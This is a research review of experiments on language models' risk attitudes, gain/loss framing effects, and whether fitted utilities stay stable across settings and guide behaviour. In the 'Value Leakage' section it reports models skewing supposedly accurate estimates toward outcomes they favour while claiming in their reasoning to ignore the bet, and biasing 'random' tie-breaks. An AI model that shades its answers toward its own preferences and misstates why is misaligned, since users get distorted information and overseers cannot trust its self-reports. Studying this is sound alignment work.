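Sometimes two designs seem to disagree only because one uses riskier gambles. Qwen3 8B was risk-neutral over tokens and risk-averse over portfolios, but its β of about 0.003 implies a utility function with very little curvature. If a token counts like a percentage point of return, an agent with this β values an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing at about 9.7 tokens, and one-token steps are too coarse to detect the difference from 10. The same agent would accept a sure return of about 7% in place of an investment with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%. One utility function therefore fits both results, although the models may also have used different procedures, since only the portfolio study required an immediate answer.

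Claude Sonnet 5's choices are harder to reconcile with each other. It valued an even chance of $5 or $15 at about $9, but valued an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing at between 9 and 10 tokens. The second gamble has the same average and a wider spread, so a risk-averse expected-utility agent can't value it more highly than the first. An agent with an exponential utility function that valued the first gamble at $9 would value the second at only about $6. Perhaps Sonnet 5 values dollars and tokens differently. It may also have responded to the wording, because the dollar questions asked it to accept or reject a sure amount, while the token questions asked it to choose between A and B.

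Llama 4 Maverick was slightly risk-seeking when it chose tokens for itself, and risk-neutral over dollars when the question stated the expected value. In a separate set of gambles without any story, it became more cautious as the amounts grew. Its written reasoning for those gambles suggests that this happened because it treated the decision maker's attitude to risk as missing information and assumed a default, sometimes risk-neutral and sometimes risk-averse, depending on the stakes.

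## Gain and loss framing experiments on language models

Changing the style of a simple token gamble hardly affects the choices of most leading models tested on it. Many models do choose differently when the same outcomes are described as losses instead of gains, particularly when they answer without reasoning or when the question gives them nothing to calculate. But some published framing effects come from descriptions that differ in substance, or from options so close in value that either choice fits the same preference ranking.

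### What a clean test needs

The two descriptions must give the same outcomes with the same probabilities. "A 60% chance of success" and "a 40% chance of not succeeding" qualify, but winning $10 and losing $10 don't. The scenarios should also be new, so that a model can't answer from memory, as it might with the disease problem.

Experimenters also need to know how often answers change when the wording stays the same. A model that picks the sure option 70% of the time will give different answers to two identical questions 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

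Finally, the model must have a strict preference, because a model that is indifferent between two options can choose a different one under each wording without contradicting itself. Making one option slightly better under the second wording rules out this explanation. Suppose a model chooses saving 200 lives for sure over a gamble, but under the second wording chooses the same gamble over saving 210 for sure. It would have to value the gamble no more than saving 200 lives for sure and at least as much as saving 210, which is impossible if it prefers to save more lives.

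### Advice on high-stakes decisions

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 240 new scenarios about health, finance, careers and legal disputes. GPT-5 drafted the scenarios, and the researchers selected and edited them. In each one, someone must decide whether to act, for instance by adopting a treatment, and the chance of a good outcome is 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. The gain wording states this chance, and the loss wording states the chance that the good outcome won't happen. The models recommended "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and rated the risk from 1 to 5.

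The recommendation differed between the two wordings in 2,153 of 6,644 comparisons, or 32.4%.

| Model | Recommendation changed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 21.6% |

Random variation explains little of this. The researchers rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style and gave each version to three models three times. Answers to the same wording disagreed in 7.1% of comparisons, compared with 34.3% for answers to opposite wordings.

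Only 42 comparisons, or 0.6%, switched between "yes" and "no". All the other changes were to or from "uncertain". In 1,301 cases a model answered "uncertain" to the gain wording and "no" to the loss wording, and in 681 it answered "yes" to the gain wording and "uncertain" to the loss wording. Together these make up 94% of the changes that involved "uncertain", so when the answer changed, loss wording nearly always made the advice less favourable to acting.

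If models weighted stated probabilities as people do, loss wording would make acting look better. An agent using the 1992 weights treats a stated 20% chance of success as 26%, but it treats a stated 80% chance of not succeeding as 61%, which leaves 39% for success. The models instead rated the risk 0.29 points higher on average under loss wording, and the increase was largest, at 0.54 points, when the chance of success was 20%. The usual human distortion of the stated probability therefore doesn't explain the shift.

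### What a move to "uncertain" shows

A reversal from "yes" to "no" would mean that the model ranks acting above not acting under one wording and below it under the other. A move from "yes" to "uncertain" is weaker evidence of a change in preference, because the model might assign the action the same value but be less likely to give a definite answer.

Reversals may be rare only because the model can answer "uncertain", so their rarity doesn't show that the ranking is stable. Suppose a model scores the net benefit of acting from −1 to 1 and answers "yes" above 0.3, "no" below −0.3 and "uncertain" in between. If loss wording lowers every score by 0.2, it can turn "yes" into "uncertain" (0.4 becomes 0.2) or "uncertain" into "no" (−0.2 becomes −0.4). It can't turn "yes" into "no", because the scores for those answers are more than 0.6 apart. But if the model had to choose between "yes" and "no"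 and switched at zero, the same drop would reverse every answer with a score between 0 and 0.2.

The risk ratings fit this second account better, since they suggest that the wording changed how the models assessed the action. People who rated 140 pairs of responses without knowing the wording also found that the models presented more risk after loss wording, by 0.27 points on a five-point scale. A forced choice would show how often such shifts reverse a preference.

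### Forced choices between a sure option and a gamble

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tests how models choose between a safe option and a risky one in four scenarios. Each scenario puts 600 units at risk: people in an outbreak, thousands of dollars in a reserve fund, municipal equipment in a storm, or hectares of forest in a wildfire. The safe option saves 200 for certain, and the risky one saves all or none. Every scenario has a gain version ("200 people are saved for certain") and a loss version ("400 people will die for certain").

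Before choosing, a model could open some of seven information cards, on topics such as cost, reliability and the worst case. The limit was two, three or four cards, depending on the condition, and another condition had no cards. The models answered without reasoning, 30 times per version, with the options in random order. The table shows how often they chose the safe option under gain wording, then under loss wording.

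| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 38% | 100% / 89% | 100% / 94% | 100% / 96% |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 59% | 99% / 84% | 100% / 91% | 100% / 94% |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% / 28% | 98% / 97% | 99% / 93% | 100% / 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 70% | 98% / 81% | 100% / 91% | 98% / 92% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% / 5% | 99% / 55% | 99% / 71% | 99% / 68% |
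| GPT-4o mini | 83% / 23% | 96% / 60% | 98% / 38% | 100% / 34% |

Without cards, the majority choice reversed in four of the six language models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash still usually chose the safe option under loss wording, but much less often than under gain wording. A random utility model with fixed utilities and fixed noise predicts the same rate of safe choices for both wordings, so it fits none of the six language models.

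The reversals may not rule out a single ranking if the options are close in value. In the outbreak and storm scenarios, the gamble has a one-in-three chance of keeping all 600, so both options keep 200 on average. A model that ranked options by the expected number kept would be indifferent between them, so the wording could change its choice without changing its ranking.

Ties are a less natural explanation for the other two scenarios, where the chance of success is between 10% and 50%. At the midpoint of 30%, the gamble keeps 180 on average, less than the sure 200, and Llama 4 Maverick would be indifferent only if it took the chance to be exactly one third. Yet it chose the safe option so rarely under loss wording that it must have gambled at least 80% of the time in every scenario. Offering a sure 210 instead would show whether ties explain the results in all four scenarios.

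Memory of the disease problem can't explain the whole effect either. Without cards, every model showed a gap of at least 23 points when the gain scenarios were the outbreak and the fund and the loss scenarios were the storm and the wildfire. But memory may explain some of the gap that remained once models had cards. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, most of that remaining gap came from the sentence about 400 deaths. Without the outbreak scenario, their gaps with cards were no more than 3 points.

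The cards are a poor test of whether more information makes a model less sensitive to framing. Most of their content counts against the gamble, so they could raise the share of safe choices under loss wording even if the wording mattered as much as before. Models with cards also answered in two steps instead of one. For GPT-4o mini, the gap grew from 36 points with two cards to 66 points with four.

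The researchers also gave the original four scenarios to 198 students, who could open up to four cards.

| Cards opened | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 69% | 49% |
| 2 or 3 | 66% | 70% |
| 4 | 67% | 61% |

Across all decisions, the students chose the safe option 67% of the time under gain wording and 56% under loss wording. This 11-point gap is much smaller than the gap for any model without cards, but the comparison is rough. Every student saw the outbreak and the fund first, worded only as gains, and then the storm and the wildfire, worded only as losses, so the topic or the order could account for the difference. The students also chose how many cards to open, so the table doesn't show that reading more made them less sensitive to the wording.

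### Whether reasoning protects a model

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared how 20 models and 360 people chose between paired gambles. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly chose by expected value and barely responded to gain and loss framing. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash responded strongly, more than people did. Training in mathematical reasoning seems to explain the difference, because versions of the same open model with and without that training fell into different groups.

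This study's framing measure gives a model a perfect score if it picks an option in the gain version exactly as often as it rejects that option in the loss version. This standard is right for an expected-value maximiser when the loss version turns every win into a loss of the same size. But wins and losses are different outcomes, so a model can follow a single ranking of lotteries without reversing its choice.

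An agent that always dislikes risk might take a sure win of $10 over a 50% chance of winning $20, and a sure loss of $10 over a 50% chance of losing $20. One concave utility function fits both choices, yet the agent gets the worst possible score. Someone who takes the sure win but gambles on the loss gets a perfect score, although this is the pattern prospect theory attributes to a reference point. This may be why people seemed less sensitive to framing than conversational models, a result Ge and colleagues call surprising. Their study is good evidence that reasoning models apply expected value to both gains and losses, but weaker evidence that conversational models lack a single ranking.

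Reasoning models were also less consistent in the advice study, where the recommendations of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed in about a third of comparisons. A model usually can't avoid framing effects in those scenarios by calculating expected value, because they give a probability but not values for all the outcomes. It can work out that a 40% chance of failure means a 60% chance of success, but it still has to judge whether 60% is good enough.

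### Stories and equations

*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) shows the sharpest contrast between stories and calculations. Five models chose between a sure 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point and a 25% chance of 2 points, which all have the same expected value. The stories included a championship game, a career change, a business merger and several international crises.

In the championship game, models took the riskiest option in 86% of answers when their team was behind and in 1% when the score was tied. In the career story, the loss framing instead made them more cautious, with 87% choosing the guaranteed job when their industry was in decline and 42% when they had a chance to advance. Framing made little difference in the merger story. Models with extended reasoning were no less affected than the others.

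These results don't show that the models lack a single ranking, because the facts change along with the wording. A coach who cared only about winning would have more reason to gamble when 15 points behind with two minutes left than when tied, because the trailing team has much less to lose. Likewise, a guaranteed job is worth more to someone whose industry is collapsing.

Payne then gave GPT-4o and o3 a version in mathematical notation, with no story. The models called the three options equally good in 98% and 100% of answers, whether the notation represented gains or losses. However, the problem specified a linear value function, so the models were applying a stated utility function rather than revealing their own. When they had to pick one option, both chose the sure 0.5 points every time under both framings. This could reflect a preference for certainty, which o3 gave as its reason in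 one answer, or a habit of choosing the first action, since the sure option was always labelled action 1.

### Framing by values, time and vividness

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied other ways to reword a choice while keeping its facts. They took about 24,000 moral dilemmas, triage decisions, court cases and conflicts between social roles, and rewrote each in up to three ways. One version emphasised values that favoured the option the model had not chosen. Another framed that option around the short term and the model's choice around the long term. The third described the unchosen option more vividly. The table shows how often the model's choice changed, with the rate for ordinary paraphrases in brackets.

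| What the rewrite changed | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 39.9% (18.0%) | 36.3% (21.4%) | 47.2% (21.5%) |
| Time | 30.2% (23.3%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 37.9% (19.8%) |
| Vividness | 17.4% (18.5%) | 8.6% (11.3%) | 14.0% (14.0%) |

Vivid language had no more effect than a paraphrase, so it gives no evidence of a framing effect. The other two wording changes had clear effects, but the options are not lotteries, so the results only help show whether a ranking of options is stable across wordings.

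The rewritten versions aren't always equivalent, either. One example changes "a post with harmful ideology" to "a contested idea raising an open debate", which is a different assessment of the post. Llama changed 79% of its triage choices when the time description changed, compared with 12% of its choices in moral dilemmas. Some of the triage changes may be sensible, because a patient who needs help immediately may have a stronger claim than one who can wait.

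The researchers also examined the models' activations with a *logit lens*, which converts the activations at each layer into scores for text tokens as if that layer were the last. When the choice changed, the activations differed from those in other runs mainly in the later layers. After the time rewrites, Mistral's activations pointed towards words such as "immediate" and "instantly". So the wording changes the computation that leads to the choice, as well as the style of the answer. This doesn't show that the model first formed a stable preference and then overrode it, though an earlier preference might exist in a form that the logit lens can't read.

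*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is sometimes cited alongside this work, but its test of presentation varies the order of the options, not whether they are framed as gains or losses. Order affected the choice in 30% of comparisons for GPT-4o mini, 56% for Llama 3.3 70B and 66% for Qwen 2.5 72B. In those cases the model contradicted itself across equivalent descriptions, unless the options were tied, but the results are weak evidence of how a model treats losses.

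### What the wording may tell the listener

A framing effect may not show that a model's preferences are unstable, because two descriptions with the same literal meaning can carry different information. If 600 people are at risk, a listener may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. Suppose the listener therefore expects the sure option to save 240 people after hearing the first description but 160 after hearing the second, while the gamble saves 200 on average in both cases. A listener who wants to save as many people as possible will choose the sure option after the first description and the gamble after the second, with the same utility function both times. Payne cites work by David Mandel in which the human framing effect largely disappears once researchers account for how people interpret such numbers.

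The advice study mostly avoids this problem because its outcomes are binary, so a 40% chance of not succeeding means a 60% chance of success. In addition, 22.8% of recommendations still changed when the models were told to identify both probabilities and base their advice on them, so missing information is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

In the gambles, one information card describes what each option would save and another describes what it would lose. Most models usually opened the worst-case and reliability cards, so after loss wording they read more about what could go wrong. Llama 4 Maverick opened the benefits card more often, yet its framing gap was still 28 points with three cards and 32 with four. Its choices seem to depend on the wording even when it has probably read both descriptions.

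A user's wording may also reveal what they want. Someone who asks about the chance that a treatment will fail may be worried, and an adviser could reasonably respond with more caution. This signal remains even if the probabilities in the two framings are exact complements, or if the prompt tells the model to calculate the complement. An experimenter could remove it by telling the model that a coin toss decided the wording. If the answers still changed with the wording, the user's apparent wishes would be a poor explanation.

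The reply about wishes is consistent with a stable utility function only if the outcomes include the user's attitude as well as the treatment. That may describe a helpful assistant well, but such a function can't predict the model's advice from the medical facts alone.

### Consistent inputs and consistent preferences

The most effective remedy in the advice study was to restate each problem in a standard form that gives both probabilities, for example a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure. The study compared this with an instruction to ignore the framing, using three models and 32 scenarios.

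| Condition | Recommendation changed | Reversed between yes and no | Extra risk under loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational wording | 34.2% | 0.5% | 0.36 points |
| Instruction to use both probabilities | 22.8% | 1.6% | 0.15 points |
| Standard form | 6.7% | 0.3% | −0.01 points |

The rate for the standard form is close to the 7.1% at which models gave different answers to identical questions. This is roughly what we should expect, because any model should give the same answer to two descriptions that turn into nearly the same text. For example, if a model recommends against acting whenever the first number it reads is a chance of failure, a standard form that always starts with the chance of success would make its advice perfectly consistent without changing that habit.

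Standardising the wording makes the input consistent but doesn't change the model's preferences. If a company always restated users' questions in a standard form before passing them to the model, its system's advice would be more predictable, and for these questions the whole system might act on a single ranking. The framing effect could return whenever the system failed to recognise a probability, or if someone chose a different standard form.

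Hwang and colleagues tried to reduce framing effects by telling their models to judge objectively, but the instruction raised the share of choices that changed between framings from 22–32% to 51–53%. With two options, random answers would differ half the time, so the instruction may have made the answers erratic rather than making the models more sensitive to framing.

The paper's method, VALIGN, instructs the model to rely on core values and changes its activations in two ways. It adds a direction taken from the model's description of its own values and removes four directions that respond strongly to time and vividness. The share of changed choices fell from 28.6% to 13.2% in Llama, from 21.9% to 18.2% in Mistral and from 32.3% to 21.1% in Qwen.

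Removing directions does not seem to explain all of the improvement. In Llama, the rate for the value rewrites fell from 39.9% to 12.8%, even though the four removed directions came only from the time and vividness rewrites. The rate was about as low (11.9%) with those four directions left in place, so the improvement came from the instruction and the added direction. This is some evidence of a firmer ranking, but a model can also become consistent by ignoring relevant facts. Removing the directions that respond to time could make it insensitive to real urgency, so a good test would check that the model still changes its choice when a patient's condition changes.

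Steering in *CogBias* is less convincing as a targeted remedy. It reduced the order effect by about 28%, but random changes to the activations reduced the biases in the study almost as much. In Qwen, steering against the order effect also lowered scores on other benchmarks by about 11 percentage points, and prompts that warned against the bias barely changed it.

Training in mathematical reasoning comes closer to giving a model consistent preferences, at least for gambles with stated payoffs, because ranking gambles by expected value gives the same order from any reference point. But it also makes the model risk-neutral, so it would not suit a developer who wants a model that is consistently cautious however a gamble is described.

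## Whether fitted utilities hold across tasks and guide behaviour

Developers would like to measure a model's utilities once and use them to predict what it will do at work. This works only if the utilities stay the same across tasks and affect what the model does when nobody is asking about its preferences. Language models mostly keep the broad order of their preferences across tasks, but the finer order and the size of the trade-offs shift. Their preferences predict their advice well but barely predict the quality of their work.

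### The same choice inside a Reddit post

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026, *LLMs Contain Multitudes*) gave five models the same pairwise choices in five settings. In the neutral setting, the model saw only the question. In the other four, they told the model it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and instructed it to reason within that setting before choosing. The models made over 1.2 million choices in total.

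Some of the questions compared 15 countries on traits such as democracy, life expectancy and "vibes". Changing the setting altered Llama 3.3 70B's choices by more than chance would in 22 of 60 comparisons. Paraphrasing did so in 3 of 30, and changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150.

The other questions covered 50 outcomes from six areas, including deaths prevented in different regions, money gained or owed, and animals saved. Trhlik and colleagues fitted a separate Thurstonian scale for each setting. The scales ranked the outcomes in nearly the same order, with an average correlation of 0.96 between pairs of settings. But that figure mostly reflects large differences in value between outcomes, as Mazeika's correlations between wordings did, and many outcomes changed rank.

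| Model | Outcomes that changed rank between settings | Highest exchange rate divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 2.15 |
| Qwen3 30B | 70% | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 3.68 |

An exchange rate here is the utility of one outcome divided by the utility of another, with "no change" assigned a utility of zero. For each pair of outcomes, the researchers divided the highest rate across the five settings by the lowest. The last column gives the median of these ratios for each model, which averages 2.47 across models.

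Some of the changes affect conclusions about safety. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a single death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other settings. Only the Reddit setting gave more unusual rankings than the neutral one, so a bare questionnaire is one context among several rather than a baseline.

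### What a factor of 2.47 means

Suppose that, in a news article, preventing a death has twice the utility of saving 100 elephants. If the agent maximises expected utility with these numbers, it will give up saving the elephants for certain in exchange for any chance above 50% of preventing the death. In a Reddit post where the exchange rate is 2.47 times higher, preventing the death has 4.94 times the utility of saving the elephants, so the agent needs only a chance above about 20%. Offered a 35% chance, it would save the elephants in the article but gamble on preventing the death in the Reddit post.

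This example compares the two most extreme of five settings. The factor between two typical settings was 1.55, which would lower the required chance from 50% to 32%. When the researchers compared human lives with large sums of money, the highest rate was 1.89 times the lowest.

The study didn't include gambles, so the example assumes that utilities fitted to choice frequencies also describe attitudes to risk, which may not be true. The factor also can't be read directly as a number of elephants. If utility is proportional to the number saved, a death is worth 200 elephants in the article and 494 in the post, but a curved utility function would give different numbers.

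Part of the 2.47 must be estimation error, because the highest of five noisy estimates exceeds the lowest even if nothing has changed. For one pair in twenty, the highest rate was on average at least 38 times the lowest. These extreme results are the least reliable, because when the outcome in the denominator has a utility near zero, a small change in that utility has a large effect on the exchange rate. If it falls from 0.10 to 0.02, the rate rises fivefold, although the model's preferences have barely changed.

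### Improving one option

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, kept the task the same and varied how good one of the options was. They took statements from Mazeika's list of outcomes and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three better and three worse versions of each, forming a ladder. One ladder might run from a country that tolerates mild criticism of its government to one that protects all peaceful speech. They avoided ladders whose steps differ only in quantity. After checks by people and another model, 100 ladders remained.

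They compared all seven versions with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. As the option improves, a model with a stable ranking should choose it over the same fixed statement at least as often. Across 16 model configurations, this held for an average of only 59.5% of the series of comparisons. Yet when models chose directly between two versions of the same option, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average.

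These results can contradict each other. For example, a model's preferences form a cycle if it prefers the freer country to the less free one, the less free one to a cure for a disease, and the cure to the freer country.

The score is harsh, however, because one small dip fails a whole series of seven. It can also be too generous, since a model that always picks the fixed statement passes without responding to the ladder at all. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1% with reasoning on, but its choices changed relatively little along the ladders. A base version of GLM-4.5, trained only on text prediction, had the lowest score, 10.1%. The researchers read that model's probabilities directly instead of counting answers, so even a tiny dip counted against it. Its choices still fitted a rising curve better than those of most other models.

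Reasoning raised the scores of the three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%. Larger models didn't reliably score higher. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 mini scored 74.3% and the full GPT-5.4 scored 58.6%, which is hard to reconcile with Mazeika's claim that coherence grows with scale.

### Long answers, games and shopping

A model may also rank values differently when it writes at length than when it makes short decisions. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, gave small open models 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. They inferred each model's value preferences from its short decisions, and separately from the order in which it presented 5, 10 or 20 arguments. The two sets of preferences correlated only weakly. Training the models to follow instructions and human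 preferences modestly improved the match.

The order of arguments is an indirect measure of preference, even though the models were prompted to put their preferred values first, because a writer may save the best argument for the end or group related points. Repeated long answers from the same model also didn't fully agree, and this noise would weaken any correlation with the short decisions.

Games give more direct evidence because the model has to choose. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how much models cared about their own payoff, a partner's payoff and the environment. Models appeared to care more about the partner and the environment when answering standard questionnaires than when playing strategic games. A model's best move in a game also depends on what it expects its partner to do, so wrong assumptions about those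 expectations could distort the estimated preferences.

Shopping choices also depend on the setting. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model chose the premium version of a product more than twice as often when the prompt suggested pleasure as when it suggested practical use. Some of these prompts change what the buyer wants, for instance by calling the purchase a special treat. Changing the payment method from a checking account to a gift card comes closer to redescribing the same choice, and it raised premium choices by only 36%.

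### General principles and particular choices

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, tested whether models follow the principles they state. They wrote 23 general questions, each with ten paraphrases, and matched them with specific scenarios. Their score is the difference between how often a model endorses a principle in general and how often its specific choices follow it, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (a complete reversal). The average was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old models. On questions about risk, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.47 and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 0.26.

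Many of these gaps don't show inconsistent preferences. For example, one general question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, while the matching scenario tells the model that it is Peter, who earns $80,000 and must choose between Veronica and Flora. A model could describe most people correctly and still have Peter choose differently. In *lit review stated vs revealed preferences*, Nottingham objects to this role-play and to some of the study's other forced choices.

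General statements about risk have a similar problem. A risk-averse agent will still take a gamble if it pays enough, so we can't predict from "I avoid risk" which gambles the agent will refuse.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues propose a more precise method. They ask a model how likely each possibility is, record its decision, and estimate how much weight it must give each kind of mistake. Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% chance of having an infection and recommends treatment. If it minimises expected loss, it must count a missed infection as more than 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment (0.7/0.3). If it gives a similar patient a 40% chance and recommends against treatment, the ratio must be below 1.5 (0.6/0.4), so no single ratio fits both decisions. This test depends on the model's stated probabilities matching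 the ones that guide its decisions.

### Writing for a good cause

A model could give the same ranking in every questionnaire and still never act on it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman tested whether seven models would write better when doing so would bring about outcomes they preferred. The models' fitted utilities had predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiment, some of the rankings were disturbing, such as those that valued atheists and Muslims far above Christians.

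The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. The prompt said a sponsor would fund a named outcome if the model's entry won a competition. Each model wrote one version for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome in the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the two versions without knowing which outcomes they were for. Other comparisons changed the instructions or the cause.

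| First version | Second version | First version judged better | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome | Low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Request for effort | No such request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are world-class" | "You are skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

When told to try harder, the models wrote better essays, and the judges could detect the improvement. Preferred outcomes had little or no effect on quality. The top of the interval, 53.6%, is only 3.6 points above an even split, compared with 26.8 points when the models were told to try harder. Larger gaps in utility didn't produce larger differences in quality, and letting the models reason before writing didn't change the result.

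Harmful causes made the writing worse, which is an exception to the claim that outcomes don't matter. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that training had probably taught all the models to avoid, rather than using each model's own ranking, so the drop in quality could be a weaker form of refusal. It could also mean that outcomes affect the work only when a model strongly dislikes them. Three of the four groups of outcomes in the main comparison consisted of saved lives, so even the low-ranked options were mostly good.

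### Donations, refusals and reading tests

Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found a closer link between preferences and behaviour in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026). They measured the preferences of five unnamed frontier models over 72 possible donation recipients, then had the models advise a user on which of two recipients to support. The ranking from this advice correlated with the preference ranking at 0.94 to 0.98.

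When the models could refuse, they did so more often if the choice involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. The prompts did not instruct the models to act on their preferences, but the donation prompt described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged them to do so.

In another experiment, the models answered reading-comprehension questions in a competition whose winnings would go to one of the recipients. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, by less than one percentage point. One showed some sign of being less accurate for them, and two showed no clear effect. On harder tasks that required web searches, programming or finding security flaws, Slama and colleagues found no reliable difference. They tested only ten recipients on these tasks, with five runs per recipient on each task, and warn that they could have missed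 a small effect.

The donation result is strong evidence that the rankings carry over to a closely related question. But "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I support?" require much the same comparison, so a high correlation between the answers doesn't show whether the rankings would also guide less similar behaviour.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that many studies that found gaps between models' self-descriptions and their behaviour used poorly matched situations and broad personality traits, which predict specific actions only weakly even in people. The donation question matches the preference question well, but essay quality is only distantly related to either.

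### Values that affect estimates

In some tasks, models' values clearly affect their output. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for their most accurate estimates of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet in which they and a friend would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. The threshold was the model's median estimate without the bet, so an unbiased model's estimates would fall on the good side half the time.

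Estimates from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell on the good side of the threshold about 90% of the time, compared with about 58% for GPT-5.6. The Claude models often revised their estimates until they crossed the threshold, while writing in their reasoning that they were ignoring the bet. Such a model's own account of what guides its answer would therefore be misleading.

Preferences also affected choices that were meant to be random. When users asked them to break a tie between two leisure activities, GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the one they had separately said they preferred. In an exploratory test, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

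These results are evidence that values can guide behaviour, but not that a single scale of utilities does. The bias in the estimates was as large, or nearly as large, when the only stake was whether the user and friend had to run 200 metres naked as when it was a donation to a good or bad cause. If utility determined the size of the bias, we would expect the trivial forfeit to produce a smaller one.

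The model's number decides the outcome of the bet by itself, while a better essay only improves the chance of winning the writing competition. This may explain why outcomes affected estimates but not essays, though it doesn't explain the money transfers, where effort changed too. Also, the models with the largest bias in their estimates, from Anthropic and Google, didn't take part in the writing competition.

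### Why a preferred outcome might not improve an essay

The lack of a real reward doesn't seem to fully explain why the models didn't work harder. There is no sponsor, a model may recognise the competition as a test, and a person who didn't believe in the prize wouldn't try harder either. But the outcomes were mostly benefits to others, which an agent can care about without seeing them, and the models did respond to the harmful causes. The giraffe bet also changed the answers, though it was just as artificial.

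An agent that maximises expected utility also doesn't have to work harder for an outcome it prefers. Suppose extra effort raises the chance of winning from 10% to 12% but lowers the agent's utility by 0.05 units. The extra effort adds 0.08 units of expected utility for an outcome worth 4 units, and 0.06 for one worth 3. Both gains are larger than 0.05, so the agent works equally hard in each case. It would skip the extra effort only for an outcome worth less than 2.5 units.

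Essays and other texts for high-utility outcomes were no better than texts for an ordinary good cause, a children's hospital. If effort has no downside for a model, this could be because it does its best for every outcome it values. That explanation doesn't fit the results well, because a direct request for effort improved the hospital texts considerably.

Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may outweigh their preferences about who benefits. A model trained to satisfy the user would then write roughly as well for one acceptable cause as for another. It could still have a stable utility function, but following the user's instructions would matter far more in it than any outcome in the questionnaire. The fitted utilities would be accurate for the outcomes they covered but would omit what mostly determines the model's work. Slama and colleagues also consider a simpler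 explanation, that the preferences are learned associations that affect little besides answers to similar questions.

### Utilities that depend on the setting

A change of preference between settings may also be appropriate. Someone writing a personal video script for a user should perhaps choose what the user would choose, while a news writer should consider a wider audience. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects. Gu and colleagues similarly attribute the gaps they found to the model inferring from each scenario which principle should apply.

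This can't justify every change. A country's life expectancy is the same in a news article and a Reddit post, yet the setting also changed some answers about life expectancy and democracy. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, these answers changed in 14 of 20 comparisons, a higher rate than for matters of taste (19 of 40). Most of these changes probably involved countries close together on the trait, since the average gap between richer northern countries and the rest changed by only 0.4 places across all five models.

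A utility function that depends on the setting as well as the outcome would fit all of these choices. But it would have the same limitation as the regret formula, because a full set of utilities for these five settings would not predict choices in a sixth, such as a legal brief.

A more useful version would have one shared set of utilities and a few adjustments for features such as formality or audience. The high correlation between settings suggests that this could work, and so does the pattern in the changes. All five models favour southern countries more than usual in the video script and less than usual in the neutral setting. Researchers could test this version by fitting the shared utilities and adjustments to four settings and predicting the choices in the fifth.

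### Agents at work

None of these experiments followed a working agent as it took real risks over weeks or months. The closest are the tasks that Slama's models carried out with software tools, and the money transfers in *Value Leakage*. Researchers set up both, and neither involved a long series of gambles, so they can't show whether an agent that avoids risk in a questionnaire would also avoid it when running a budget, or whether its attitude to risk would change after a large loss.

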